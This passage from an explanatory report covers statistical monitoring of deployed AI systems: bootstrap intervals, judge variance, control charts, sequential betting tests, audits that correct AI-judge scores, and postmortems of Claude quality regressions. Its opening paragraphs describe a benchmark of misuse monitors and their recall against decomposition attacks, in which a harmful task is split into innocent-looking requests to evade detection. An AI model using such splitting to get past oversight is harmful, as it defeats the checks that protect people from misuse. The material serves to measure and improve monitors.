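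Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, show how much this can matter. They tested monitors that score an AI agent's conversations for suspicion on a scale of 1 to 10. For each monitor, they chose the most sensitive threshold that flagged no more than 10% of harmless conversations, then calculated recall at that threshold. They drew 2,000 resamples, sampling harmful and harmless conversations separately, and chose the threshold again for each resample.

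Pramod and colleagues' baseline monitor, which sees only the agent's current message, caught 78.4% of decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In 12% of the resamples, no threshold was usable because even the strictest one flagged more than 10% of the harmless conversations. The researchers counted recall as zero in those cases, so the 95% interval starts at zero. With the threshold held fixed, the textbook interval would have run from about 76% to 81% and hidden how close the monitor was to having no usable threshold. The lower bound of zero comes from the counting rule, and the 12% is more useful to report.

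The benchmark also contains two versions of each harmful decomposition task. The researchers resampled individual versions rather than pairs, so their intervals for these attacks may be somewhat too narrow.

Choosing and testing a threshold on the same data makes results look too good, and repeating the choice does not remove this bias. The bias barely affected recall. It had a larger effect on a stricter measure, which counts a harmful conversation as caught only if the first flag comes at the right time. On decomposition attacks, choosing thresholds on separate data lowered that measure by about 12 points on average.

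The people whose labels set a threshold are also a sample. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image data, sets its three cut-offs using labels from three medical experts. When the researchers resampled the experts 1,000 times, two of the cut-offs did not change, but the cut-off for mislabelled images matched the original in only about half of the resamples.

### Variation from prompts and judges

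Suppose the pharmacy chain replaces its pharmacists with an AI judge that follows a written prompt. Redrawing conversations or users cannot show how the figures would have differed with another judge or another wording, because the chain has only one judge and one prompt.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes a framework called total evaluation error to measure this variation. In a small pilot study, several judges label the same items under several wordings of the prompt, more than once. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variance comes from the items, the wordings, the judges, their combinations and the reruns. In simplified form, for N items, V wordings and M judges,

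variance of the score ≈ σ²(items)/N + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(judges)/M + σ²(items × judges)/(N × M) + …

Adding items shrinks only the terms that contain N. A standard error based on the items alone omits the other terms. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, such standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

The safety application used 141 responses from four models and three judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreement over particular items for another 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Three judges are a very small sample, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one of them.

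Collecting more data can make coverage worse, because the judge term does not shrink with N. Suppose one judge's estimate of the assistant's accuracy is 2 points above the average from a panel of judges. With 400 conversations, the interval extends about 3 points either side of the judge's estimate and will usually include the panel's average. With 10,000, it extends only 0.7 points and will almost never include that average. Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000.

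Intervals based only on reruns can be narrower still. Messing cites OpenAI's practice of redrawing recorded attempts at each problem while keeping the problems fixed. OpenAI says this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, the published rerun intervals separated 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models, while Messing's corrected intervals separated none.

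Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error in the safety application by 49%, at nine times the cost. With the original budget, using more judges on fewer items would cut it by only 9%. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) suggest having judges take turns, so that each labels an equal share of the items. This cancels the judges' average differences from the panel for the cost of a single judge, but it doesn't remove errors that all the judges share.

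The interval should include judge variation if the pharmacy chain claims that its assistant is right 87% of the time. If the chain claims only that accuracy fell between October and November, and the same judge labelled both months with the same prompt, any constant leniency cancels out of the difference. The chain can then resample only users, keeping each user's October and November conversations together. This does not work if the judge has changed, or if it scores the new version higher for its writing style.

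## When does a change in the figures justify an alarm?

The comparison of October with November was a single test, but a monitor repeats such tests for as long as the system runs. Suppose the pharmacy chain tests a fresh sample of conversations every week at the 5% level. If the assistant never changes, each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm, and the chance that all 52 tests in a year raise none is 0.95⁵², or about 7%. The chain therefore has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm a year. If it tests accuracy, benefit and harm separately, a false alarm is almost certain.

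Pooling the data reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the chain adds each week's labels to all the earlier ones and tests the growing total, the tests overlap, and the chance of a false alarm is about a third in the first year and keeps rising as long as testing continues. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this by simulating 1,000 sequences of right-or-wrong results. They recalculated an ordinary 90% lower bound for the success rate as each sequence grew. At any one sample size the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended, but the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once rose far higher.

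The simplest remedy is a stricter weekly test. At the 0.1% level, the chance of a false alarm in a year is about 5%, but the chain would take much longer to detect a real deterioration.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a monitored figure over time against a control limit, the value beyond which the operator raises an alarm. A chart's performance is measured by its average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm, and its detection delay, which is the average time between a real change and the alarm. A weekly test at the 5% level has an average run length of 1/0.05, or 20 weeks. Moving the limit further out makes false alarms less frequent but increases the detection delay.

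Suppose the assistant's accuracy has long been 88% and the pharmacists mark 120 answers a week, so the weekly figure has a standard error of about 3 points. The simplest chart raises an alarm when a single week falls below 79%, three standard errors under the usual level. False alarms would be very rare, but a fall to 85% would go undetected for most of a year because each alarm depends on only one week's figure. Two other charts combine the evidence from several weeks.

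The first is the exponentially weighted moving average. Each week the analyst updates it with the new figure x:

new average = λx + (1 − λ) × old average

With λ = 0.1, the latest week gets a tenth of the weight in the average, and each earlier week gets less than the week after it. The average varies much less than the weekly figures, with a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the chain can set the limit at about 86.1%.

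The second is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The analyst keeps a running total of the shortfalls below 88%, subtracts an allowance each week, and never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + (88 − x) − 1.5)

Weekly accuracies of 86%, 84% and 87% would give totals of 0.5, 3.0 and 2.5. While accuracy stays at 88%, the allowance keeps pulling the total back to zero. After a fall to 85%, the total rises by 1.5 a week on average, so it reaches a limit of 15 in about ten weeks. The rules compare as follows if the standard error stays at 3 points and the weeks are independent:

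| Rule for an alarm | Average weeks to a false alarm | Average weeks to detect a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| One week significantly low at the 5% level | 20 | 4 |
| One week below 79% | 740 | 44 |
| Moving average below 86.1% | about 1,000 | 10 |
| CUSUM total above 15 | about 930 | 10 |

The single-week rule with the strict limit would detect a sudden fall to 79% in about two weeks, slightly sooner than the moving average or the CUSUM. Operators therefore often run it alongside one of them.

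The independence assumption is doubtful for chatbots. Xie points out that users adapt to earlier replies and that tools and retrieved documents create feedback, so each score depends on earlier ones. An ordinary chart can then raise an alarm over a run of similar weeks when nothing has changed. Xie suggests looking for a change in how each score depends on the past, which is harder to define and test.

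### Bootstrapping a control limit

The table also assumes that the chain knows the assistant's normal accuracy exactly. If the 88% comes from an audit of 400 answers, its standard error is 1.6 points, more than twice that of the moving average. The true accuracy could easily be 86.4%, in which case the moving average would hover just above its lower limit and often fall below it, triggering false alarms. A chart that can detect small changes needs either a large baseline sample or a limit that allows for the baseline's error.

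*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2025) uses the bootstrap to set the control limit, the value beyond which a chart signals an alarm. The method is for models that predict an outcome from a set of inputs, and it tracks the model's score vector instead of its accuracy. For a single record, the score vector shows how a small change in each parameter would improve or worsen the model's fit to that record. For a straight-line model, for example, the slope's entry is proportional to the prediction error times the input.

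Fitting the model makes the score vectors average to zero over the training data. If the relation between inputs and outcomes later changes, new records will tend to pull the parameters in a common direction, and their average score vector will move away from zero. This can happen even when the error rate stays the same. The chart takes a moving average of the score vectors and measures its squared distance from zero, scaled by the vectors' usual variation.

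An earlier version of the method, by Zhang, Bui and Apley, fitted the model to half of the data and set the limit with the other half. Wu and Apley use all the data for both purposes, with two nested loops of resampling:

1. Fit the model to all n training records.
2. In the outer loop, draw n records with replacement and fit the model again. About 37% of the original records will be missing from the draw, and these stand in for future data.
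3. In the inner loop, draw score vectors with replacement from the missing records to form an artificial future stream, and calculate the chart's statistic at every point in it.
4. Repeat with 100 outer draws and 200 inner draws for each, which gives 20,000 streams. At each point in time, set the control limit at the value that the desired share of streams exceeds, such as 0.1%.

The outer loop captures the uncertainty in the fitted model and the inner loop the variation in future data. A single loop would omit the first and set the limit too low. But the nested version adds some variation of its own, because each artificial stream comes from a small pool of missing records whose average differs by chance from the true one. Once the chart has been running for a while, the variance of the moving average, as a multiple of the variance of one score, is approximately:

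| Source of the stream | Variance of the moving average | With λ = 0.01 and n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real future data | λ/(2 − λ) + 1/n | 0.0055 |
| Single loop | λ/(2 − λ) | 0.0050 |
| Nested loops, uncorrected | λ/(2 − λ) + 1/n + 1/(0.368n) | 0.0069 |

Wu and Apley write in their abstract that the standard nested bootstrap underestimates variability, but their derivation shows that it overestimates it. They also report that the uncorrected limit was typically far too high, which makes the chart slow to detect changes. Their correction shrinks the artificial moving averages by the square root of the ratio between the third variance and the first. They call it "632-like" because a bootstrap sample contains about 63.2% of the original records.

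In a test on 50 simulated data sets, each with 2,000 training records and a target of one false signal per 1,000 observations, the chart's false-alarm rate stayed close to 0.1% over 1,000 new observations without any change. The older two-sample method had a rate above 6%, more than sixty times the target. The test was hard for that method, which needs at least 10,000 records in the second half of its training data to estimate such an extreme limit. It does much better with a target of 1%.

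Wu and Apley report detection delays only for typical single runs. In the same linear example, a change at observation 201 led to an alarm at observation 258. In a simulated system of springs and masses, the chart for a small neural network raised an alarm at observation 225 when the data had little noise and at observation 307 when the data had a lot.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per observation, a pharmacy chain that marks 120 answers a week would still get a false signal about every eight weeks on average. The signals would come in bursts because the moving average changes slowly. The method also assumes independent training records, requires the true outcome for every new record, and fits the model 100 more times. That rules it out for a large language model, but the chain could use it for a small harm filter that it trains itself.

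### Testing by betting

Sequential tests let the operator check the data as often as they like. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the odds are fair and the gambler should not expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence against the claim.

Suppose the claim is that 12% of the assistant's answers are wrong, and the gambler suspects that the rate has risen to 20%. The gambler starts with 1 euro and stakes everything on each answer as follows:

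- If the answer is wrong, the money is multiplied by 0.20/0.12, or 1.67.
- If the answer is right, it is multiplied by 0.80/0.88, or 0.91.

Suppose a gambler starts with 1 euro and bets against the claim that 12% of answers are wrong. Each wrong answer multiplies the gambler's money by 1.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.91. The bet is fair if the claim is true, because 0.12 × 1.67 + 0.88 × 0.91 ≈ 1. If three of the first ten answers are wrong, the gambler has 1.67³ × 0.91⁷, or about 2.4 euros. If only one is wrong, the gambler has about 0.71 euros.

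By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that the gambler's balance ever reaches c times the starting money is at most 1/c. The chain can therefore check the balance after every answer and raise an alarm if it reaches 20 euros, and the chance of a false alarm will be at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under the gambler's suspicion divided by its probability under the claim. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) explains that these multipliers make the money grow fastest, on a logarithmic scale, when the suspicion is correct. A gambler who bets that the error rate has risen to 20%, and is right, reaches 20 euros after about 120 answers. If the rate has risen only to 15%, the same gambler will usually lose money. A gambler who bet on 15% would reach 20 euros, but only after about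 750 answers. Practical methods divide the money among several bets because the size of the change is unknown.

The probabilities are usually unknown too. Sadhuka and colleagues apply the method to single runs of AI agents, using another model's scores for each step. They estimate the likelihood ratios from past runs, then set the alarm threshold using separate successful runs, because bets based on estimated ratios may not be exactly fair. Setting the threshold this way requires at least 59 successful runs to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

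The gambler is slow to detect a change that comes late. While the error rate stays at 12%, someone who bets on 15% gradually loses money. After a year of 120 answers a week, they would typically have less than a billionth of a euro left. If the assistant then got worse, they would need almost another year just to recover their losses.

The usual solution is to start new gamblers regularly. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure starts one with each observation, and the operator raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined money reaches c. This guarantees an average run length of at least c observations before a false alarm, but no longer limits the chance of ever raising one. CUSUM is closely related, and its likelihood-ratio form follows only the gambler with the most money.

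### Ignoring harmless changes

An operator may not want an alarm for every change. The pharmacy's customers may start to ask more about sunscreen in June, and if the assistant answers those questions well, nobody needs to act. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether a chosen measure of error has risen by more than a tolerance. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound for the error rate on labelled data from before release.
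2. After release, update a lower confidence bound for the error rate with every new label, using a method that remains valid under continuous checking.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the chance of error is 2.5% for each bound, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method works with any measure that has a fixed maximum and requires no assumption about how the inputs change, but it detects changes slowly. In one simulation of the method, which used 1,000 records from before release, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the estimate and the tolerance was 5 points. With the same margins, the pharmacy chain could raise an alarm only once it had strong evidence that the error rate had risen from 12% to above 19.5%. A smaller tolerance would help, but smaller increases take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection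 via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows this for the expected delay of its own method.

The guarantee also covers gradual drift, but the monitored quantity is then the average error since release, which two bad weeks barely change after 50 good ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the same remedy of starting new tests regularly, with a guarantee on the average run length.

In one set of experiments, an image classifier trained on clean handwritten digits was given distorted ones. Only one distortion, which shifted the digits within the image, consistently did serious harm, although it looked the mildest to a person. An alarm based on how different the inputs looked would have been misleading. The method used in these experiments needs true labels, though these can arrive late, whereas *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*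 (2026) combines a few true labels with synthetic ones.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, distinguish harmless from harmful changes in another way. They score how badly the model predicted each record in a labelled set, then give each new record a p-value according to where its score ranks among the old ones. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A gambler can bet that low p-values, which indicate unusually bad predictions, will come up more often than that. One such bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 gives a gain of 40% and a p-value of 0.9 a loss of 40%.

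With plain p-values, a harmless change in the mix of inputs can trigger an alarm. WATCH corrects for this by giving more weight to old records that resemble the new inputs. A second test uses only the inputs. If only the main test raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the inputs are probably too unlike the old ones for reweighting to work.

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A somewhat younger group of patients would need no alarm. A much older group might trigger both tests, and a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would trigger only the main one.

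They also compared detection delays on three data sets in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. The delays are average numbers of observations over 200 runs:

| Data set | WATCH, single test | Podkopaev and Ramdas, single test | WATCH, with restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
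| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The single tests had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the versions with restarts had an average run length of 20,000 observations. WATCH was three to five times as fast in the first comparison, but in the second it had a clear advantage only on the superconductor data. Betting on unweighted p-values was just as fast as WATCH, so the weights reduce unnecessary alarms but don't speed up detection. WATCH can react to any change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's method reacts only to a rise in the chosen error.

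WATCH gains its speed by making stronger assumptions. The weights must be accurate, and a new record may depend on which records came before it but not on their order. The theory needs the second condition, but Prinster and colleagues added it only in a later version of the paper. They say their experiments are unaffected because the records there are independent. In a chatbot conversation, however, the next question usually depends on the latest reply, so the guarantee would not hold for individual messages. Sampling one message per user would bring the data closer to meeting the condition.

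### Finding the source and responding

After an alarm, the operator still has to decide what to do. In *Some models are useful, but when?*, Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025) compare three responses: keep the prediction model, correct its predictions with a few newly labelled records, or retrain it. Correction needs little new data, but nobody knows beforehand how well it will work after a change. Their decision rule penalises this uncertainty along with ordinary chance variation, and they set the penalties so that the rule rarely recommends action soon after training, when little should have changed.

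Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a framework that would estimate the source of a risk and respond automatically. It uses a probabilistic model of the AI system's interactions with its surroundings, in which a fast-changing part represents ordinary variation and three slow-changing hidden states represent the risks from the system's data, hardware and model. The framework predicts each interaction, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimates of the hidden states. It then adjusts how the system uses each of the three components to keep that component's estimated risk within its risk budget.

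An operator could learn more from this than from a chart, but it depends on much stronger assumptions. Banerjee and Raju prove results about false alarms, detection delay and compliance with the budgets, each under stated conditions, and give an illustrative example. They acknowledge that more than one division of risk among the three components may fit a system's behaviour. If the pharmacy assistant starts giving wrong doses, for instance, its answers may look the same whether the cause is an outdated database or a faulty model. Users and other outside influences would need their own components. Someone also has to decide how much harm each outcome represents before the budgets mean anything, whereas a betting test on pharmacists' labels requires neither a division of risk nor harm values.

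### Two losses of quality that evaluations missed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of quality problems that its tests failed to catch. One of these, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, covers August and September 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two other faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other sometimes prevented the model from choosing the most probable next word.

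Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation. It opened an investigation in late August and began deploying a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the incident as resolved on 17 September.

The misrouting was hard to detect in the first weeks because it affected so few requests. Suppose the model normally gets 88% of answers right and a misrouted request lowers that by 20 points. (Anthropic does not give the true figure.) With 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 points, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 250,000 marked answers for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With 16% affected, accuracy falls by 3.2 points, and about 640 answers would be enough. Follow-up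 messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others, which the average does not show. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic gives further reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults had different symptoms on different hardware, and the same fault could affect a prompt on one attempt but not the next. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The company had no clear way to link complaints to particular system changes, and did not immediately connect the surge of complaints on 29 August with the routing change made that day.

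Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a second episode, in March and April 2026. Again there were three causes, this time in the software around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
| Fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an hour's break | 26 March | 10 April |
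| Instruction in the system prompt to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April |

Only the second change contained a hidden fault. Internal tests of the first had shown slightly lower performance, which the company accepted in exchange for faster replies until users objected. Code reviews and automated tests missed the fault in the second because it affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions.

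The third change, an instruction added to the system prompt, showed no sign of a problem in several weeks of testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the system prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, and the company reports neither a sample size nor an interval. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the result was similar for both models. Reverting the instruction was easy, so the company did not need strong evidence to justify doing it.

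None of the three changes affected the API, through which other companies' software uses the models directly. An outside researcher who sent the same test questions through the API every day would have found no drift, even though users of Claude Code were right to complain. A monitor therefore has to test the complete product that people use.

After the first episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on its production systems. After the second, it said it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and gradually introduce changes that might reduce quality. A gradual introduction allows a better comparison than a chart of weekly averages. If the company randomly chooses which users get a change first, it can compare them with the other users in the same week, and any shift in what people ask will affect both groups alike.

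## How can accuracy be tracked when correct answers are late or missing?

Most of the charts and tests above require knowing which answers were right, but few systems provide much of that information. The pharmacy assistant holds 240,000 conversations a month, and the pharmacists can mark about 500. In medicine the correct answer often arrives late. Nobody can score a prediction of 30-day survival until 30 days have passed, so if a hospital's model deteriorates on 1 November, the first complete results come in December. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) suggests also tracking how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival. This substitute need not be perfect, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

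When only a few answers can be marked, the usual method is a random audit, in which every record has the same chance of selection, with a Wilson interval around the result. Complaints cannot replace this audit. Suppose 85% of 100,000 answers are right, and customers complain after 2% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The chain receives 4,700 complaints, and the assistant was right in only 36% of those cases. If the chain makes its complaints button easier to find, the number of complaints will rise even though the assistant's accuracy hasn't changed.

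A random audit needs many marks to be precise, because halving the width of the interval takes four times as many. A more elaborate method is worth using if it gives a narrower interval from the same number of marks, or an earlier warning, without losing coverage.

### Uncertainty as a warning sign

Some monitors use no correct answers after release. The simplest compare new inputs with the training data, but inputs can change without any loss of accuracy. Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, track the uncertainty of the model's predictions instead. Their method is for models that predict a number, such as a house price, and it resamples the training records:

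1. Draw many samples from the training records with replacement, and fit the model again to each.
2. For a new input, collect the refitted models' predictions. If they differ widely, the prediction depends heavily on which records happened to be in the training data.
3. Measure each refitted model's errors on the records missing from its sample. These errors tend to be too large, because each refitted model learns from fewer distinct records, so blend them with the errors on the records it does contain.
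4. Combine the spread from step 2 with the errors from step 3, and cut off the extremes to get an interval around the original model's prediction.

This produces a prediction interval, which should contain the outcome of a single new record a stated share of the time. On eight public data sets, the actual share for decision trees differed from the target by 5.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.7 for the older bootstrap method that Mougan and Nielsen set out to improve.

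To test the method as a monitor, they sorted each data set by one feature, cut it into thirds and trained a model on the middle third. The outer thirds then supplied unfamiliar inputs. They compared the uncertainty in a moving window of 50 records with the model's actual error, after standardising both. The table gives the average gap between the two, alongside the gap for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to compare new inputs with old ones. Lower is better:

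| Model | Uncertainty | Comparison of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Poisson regression | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Decision tree | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Neural network | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Uncertainty tracked the error more closely for five of the six models, but the results varied so much that the smaller differences may mean little. For random forests, comparing inputs worked clearly better, although the paper's text describes the two methods as on par. None of the figures is impressive when roughly compared with a monitor that always showed the average, which would have a gap of about 0.8 if the errors followed a bell curve.

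The method has a clearer advantage when a harmless input changes. In a test on house prices, Mougan and Nielsen shifted two measures of floor area and a column of random noise by the same large amount. Comparisons of inputs flagged all three, but an analysis of what drove the uncertainty identified only the floor areas.

Uncertainty can stay low while a model is wrong, because new outcomes never enter the calculation. The errors in step 3 come from the training data, and the spread in step 2 depends only on the new input. Suppose house prices fall by 15% after a rise in interest rates, while the houses on sale are much the same as before. All the refitted models were trained on the old prices, so their predictions still agree and the intervals stay just as narrow. Mougan and Nielsen's tests could not reveal this weakness, because sorting records by a feature changes the inputs but not the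 relation between inputs and outcomes.

Refitting a large language model hundreds of times is impractical. An operator can instead regenerate its responses and check whether they agree, but like refitting, this misses errors that the model repeats consistently. For example, if a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a medicine, the pharmacy assistant may still give the old dose in ten out of ten responses.

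### Correcting an automatic score with an audit

An AI judge can mark every conversation, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small random audit to estimate the judge's average error and correct for it. Write f for the judge's mark on an answer and y for the pharmacists' mark, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For any answer, y = f + (y − f), so the same is true of the averages. The judge supplies f for every answer, and the audit supplies an estimate of the average of y − f:

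estimated accuracy = average f on all records + average (y − f) on audited records

Suppose the judge marks 90% of 100,000 answers right, and the pharmacists audit 500 of them at random:

| | Pharmacists: right | Pharmacists: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 425 | 35 |
| Judge: wrong | 10 | 30 |

The judge passed 92% of these 500 answers and the pharmacists passed 87%, so the judge's score is 5 points too high. The judge passed 90% of all answers, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 5 = 85%. The audit alone would have given 87%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge's pass rate was lower on all answers than on the audited ones, which suggests that the audit happened to draw slightly easier questions.

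Zrnic (2024), in *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap*, puts an interval around such estimates by resampling records. The computer redraws the audited records with replacement, keeping each one's two marks together, and redraws the unaudited records separately. It recalculates the estimate each time and takes the usual percentile interval, which for the pharmacy runs from about 82.4% to 87.6%. For a simple average like this one, a formula gives nearly the same answer:

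standard error ≈ √[Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n]

With N = 100,000, the first term hardly matters. The second depends on how often the judge and the pharmacists disagree. They disagree on 45 of the 500 answers, so the interval extends 2.6 points either side of the estimate, compared with 2.9 for the audit alone. The pharmacists would have to mark about 650 answers to get the same precision without the judge. With more than about 58 disagreements and the same net error, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the audit alone.

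*PPI++* (2023), which uses formulas instead of the bootstrap, avoids this loss by multiplying the judge's marks by a factor λ wherever they appear in the estimate. For an average, the best value is

λ = Cov(f, y) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

If the judge's marks are unrelated to the pharmacists', λ is zero and the result is the same as an ordinary audit's. For the pharmacy, λ is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 85.7%, with an interval of ±2.5 points.

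Zrnic tested the bootstrap on fully labelled data by hiding most of the labels, across 100 random splits for each task. For the share of spiral galaxies, estimated from photographs, the bootstrap and formula intervals were about equally wide, and both were much narrower than intervals from the labelled records alone. For the median activity of a gene, the bootstrap intervals were clearly the narrowest. Coverage was close to the 90% target, except for a slight shortfall in one analysis of US census data.

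Zrnic also tried treating the predictions as true labels. For correlations in the census data, this gave very narrow intervals that never contained the true value. The pharmacy chain would make the same mistake if it reported only the judge's score of 90%, give or take 0.2 points.

Analysts can also adapt the bootstrap to audits that sample whole clusters or give some records a higher chance of selection, as *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) notes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) compares uniform random audits with several rules for choosing records, including rules based on the judges' uncertainty or disagreement. Concentrating on doubtful records can reduce the number that need marking, but the analyst then has to know each record's chance of selection and weight the record accordingly.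 For example, a record with a 1-in-50 chance of selection gets a weight of 50.

Small audits are still a problem, as with the plain bootstrap. If the judge and the pharmacists had agreed on every audited answer, the correction would be zero in every resample.

A correction can also go out of date. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes more persuasively, and the judge now overestimates accuracy by 9 points instead of 5. If the chain kept using October's correction, it would overstate November's accuracy by 4 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a study of direct and AI-assisted audits, assumes representative sampling and a stable verifier, and does not fully model errors in the human labels. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses how to distinguish a change in the system from a change in the judge. A fresh audit each month keeps the accuracy figure valid whether the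 system or the judge changes, provided the pharmacists' standards have not changed.

### Raising an alarm with fewer marks

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses the corrected estimate to trigger an alarm. Like Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, it compares error bounds from before and after release, but it calculates both bounds using true labels and synthetic labels from another model. The bounds come from sequential methods rather than a bootstrap.

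The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the synthetic labels are, but the operator needs some randomly chosen true labels at every step. The operator must also set λ using only earlier data, because fitting λ to the current data could bias the estimate.

In the main experiments, each step supplied one record with a true label and 15 without. One test used photographs that gradually became noisier. In another, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, answered benchmark questions that became harder from step 200. The approximate steps were:

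| Test | Error passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with synthetic labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Harder questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

A monitor that used no true labels after release raised no alarm in the photograph test. With the synthetic labels, alarms came 30 to 40 steps sooner, but still 160 to 220 steps after the error had passed the limit. One reason for the late alarms is that the rule averages over the whole period since release.

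Better synthetic labels made a larger difference. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller and λ adjusted during monitoring, the alarm for the harder questions came at about step 450 on average. With the weakest labeller and λ fixed at 1, it came at about step 528, hardly sooner than with true labels alone. A poor labeller can delay the alarm because the corrected estimate can take a wider range of values than an ordinary error rate, and the bounds have to allow for that.

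The researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is more than many operators would accept. A stricter limit would delay all the alarms.

### Outcomes that the system's advice changes

Unlike the outputs in the examples so far, a medical warning can change the outcome it predicts. Feng and colleagues describe a system that warns hospital staff when a patient's blood pressure is about to fall dangerously low. If the staff give fluids or drugs and no episode follows, nobody can tell whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked.

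Suppose the system warns about 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 60% of those 100 would have an episode, compared with 5% of the other 900. Treatment cuts the risk to 20%. At first the staff treat 50 of the patients with a warning, and later, when they trust the system more, 90. They treat nobody else, and their choice among the 100 is unrelated to who would have had an episode:

| Measure | 50 treated | 90 treated |
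|---|---|---|
| Episodes among all patients with a warning | 40% | 24% |
| Wrong predictions among all untreated patients | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Episodes among untreated patients with a warning | 60% | 60% |

The system is the same in both columns, but its warnings seem to have become much less accurate. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective a system is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade.

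Monitoring only the untreated patients removes the effect of treatment but introduces another error. The share of wrong predictions falls from 6.8% to 5.4% because fewer high-risk patients remain in the group. If staff later lost trust in the system, the share would rise again and could trigger a false alarm. A real drop in accuracy among high-risk patients would also be hard to detect, since only ten of them go untreated.

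Statistically, the best solution is to withhold the predictions from a random group of patients. Those patients might miss a useful warning, so Feng and colleagues say the ethics need examining first. The loss could be serious, since TREWS, a sepsis warning system, has reduced hospital deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, show when records of untreated patients are enough. They compare predicted and actual risk among untreated patients at each level of predicted risk, which is why the last row of the table stays at 60%. This conditional monitoring works if either of two conditions holds:

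- Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. If doctors also rely on other recorded facts, such as age, the analyst can compare patients who share those too.
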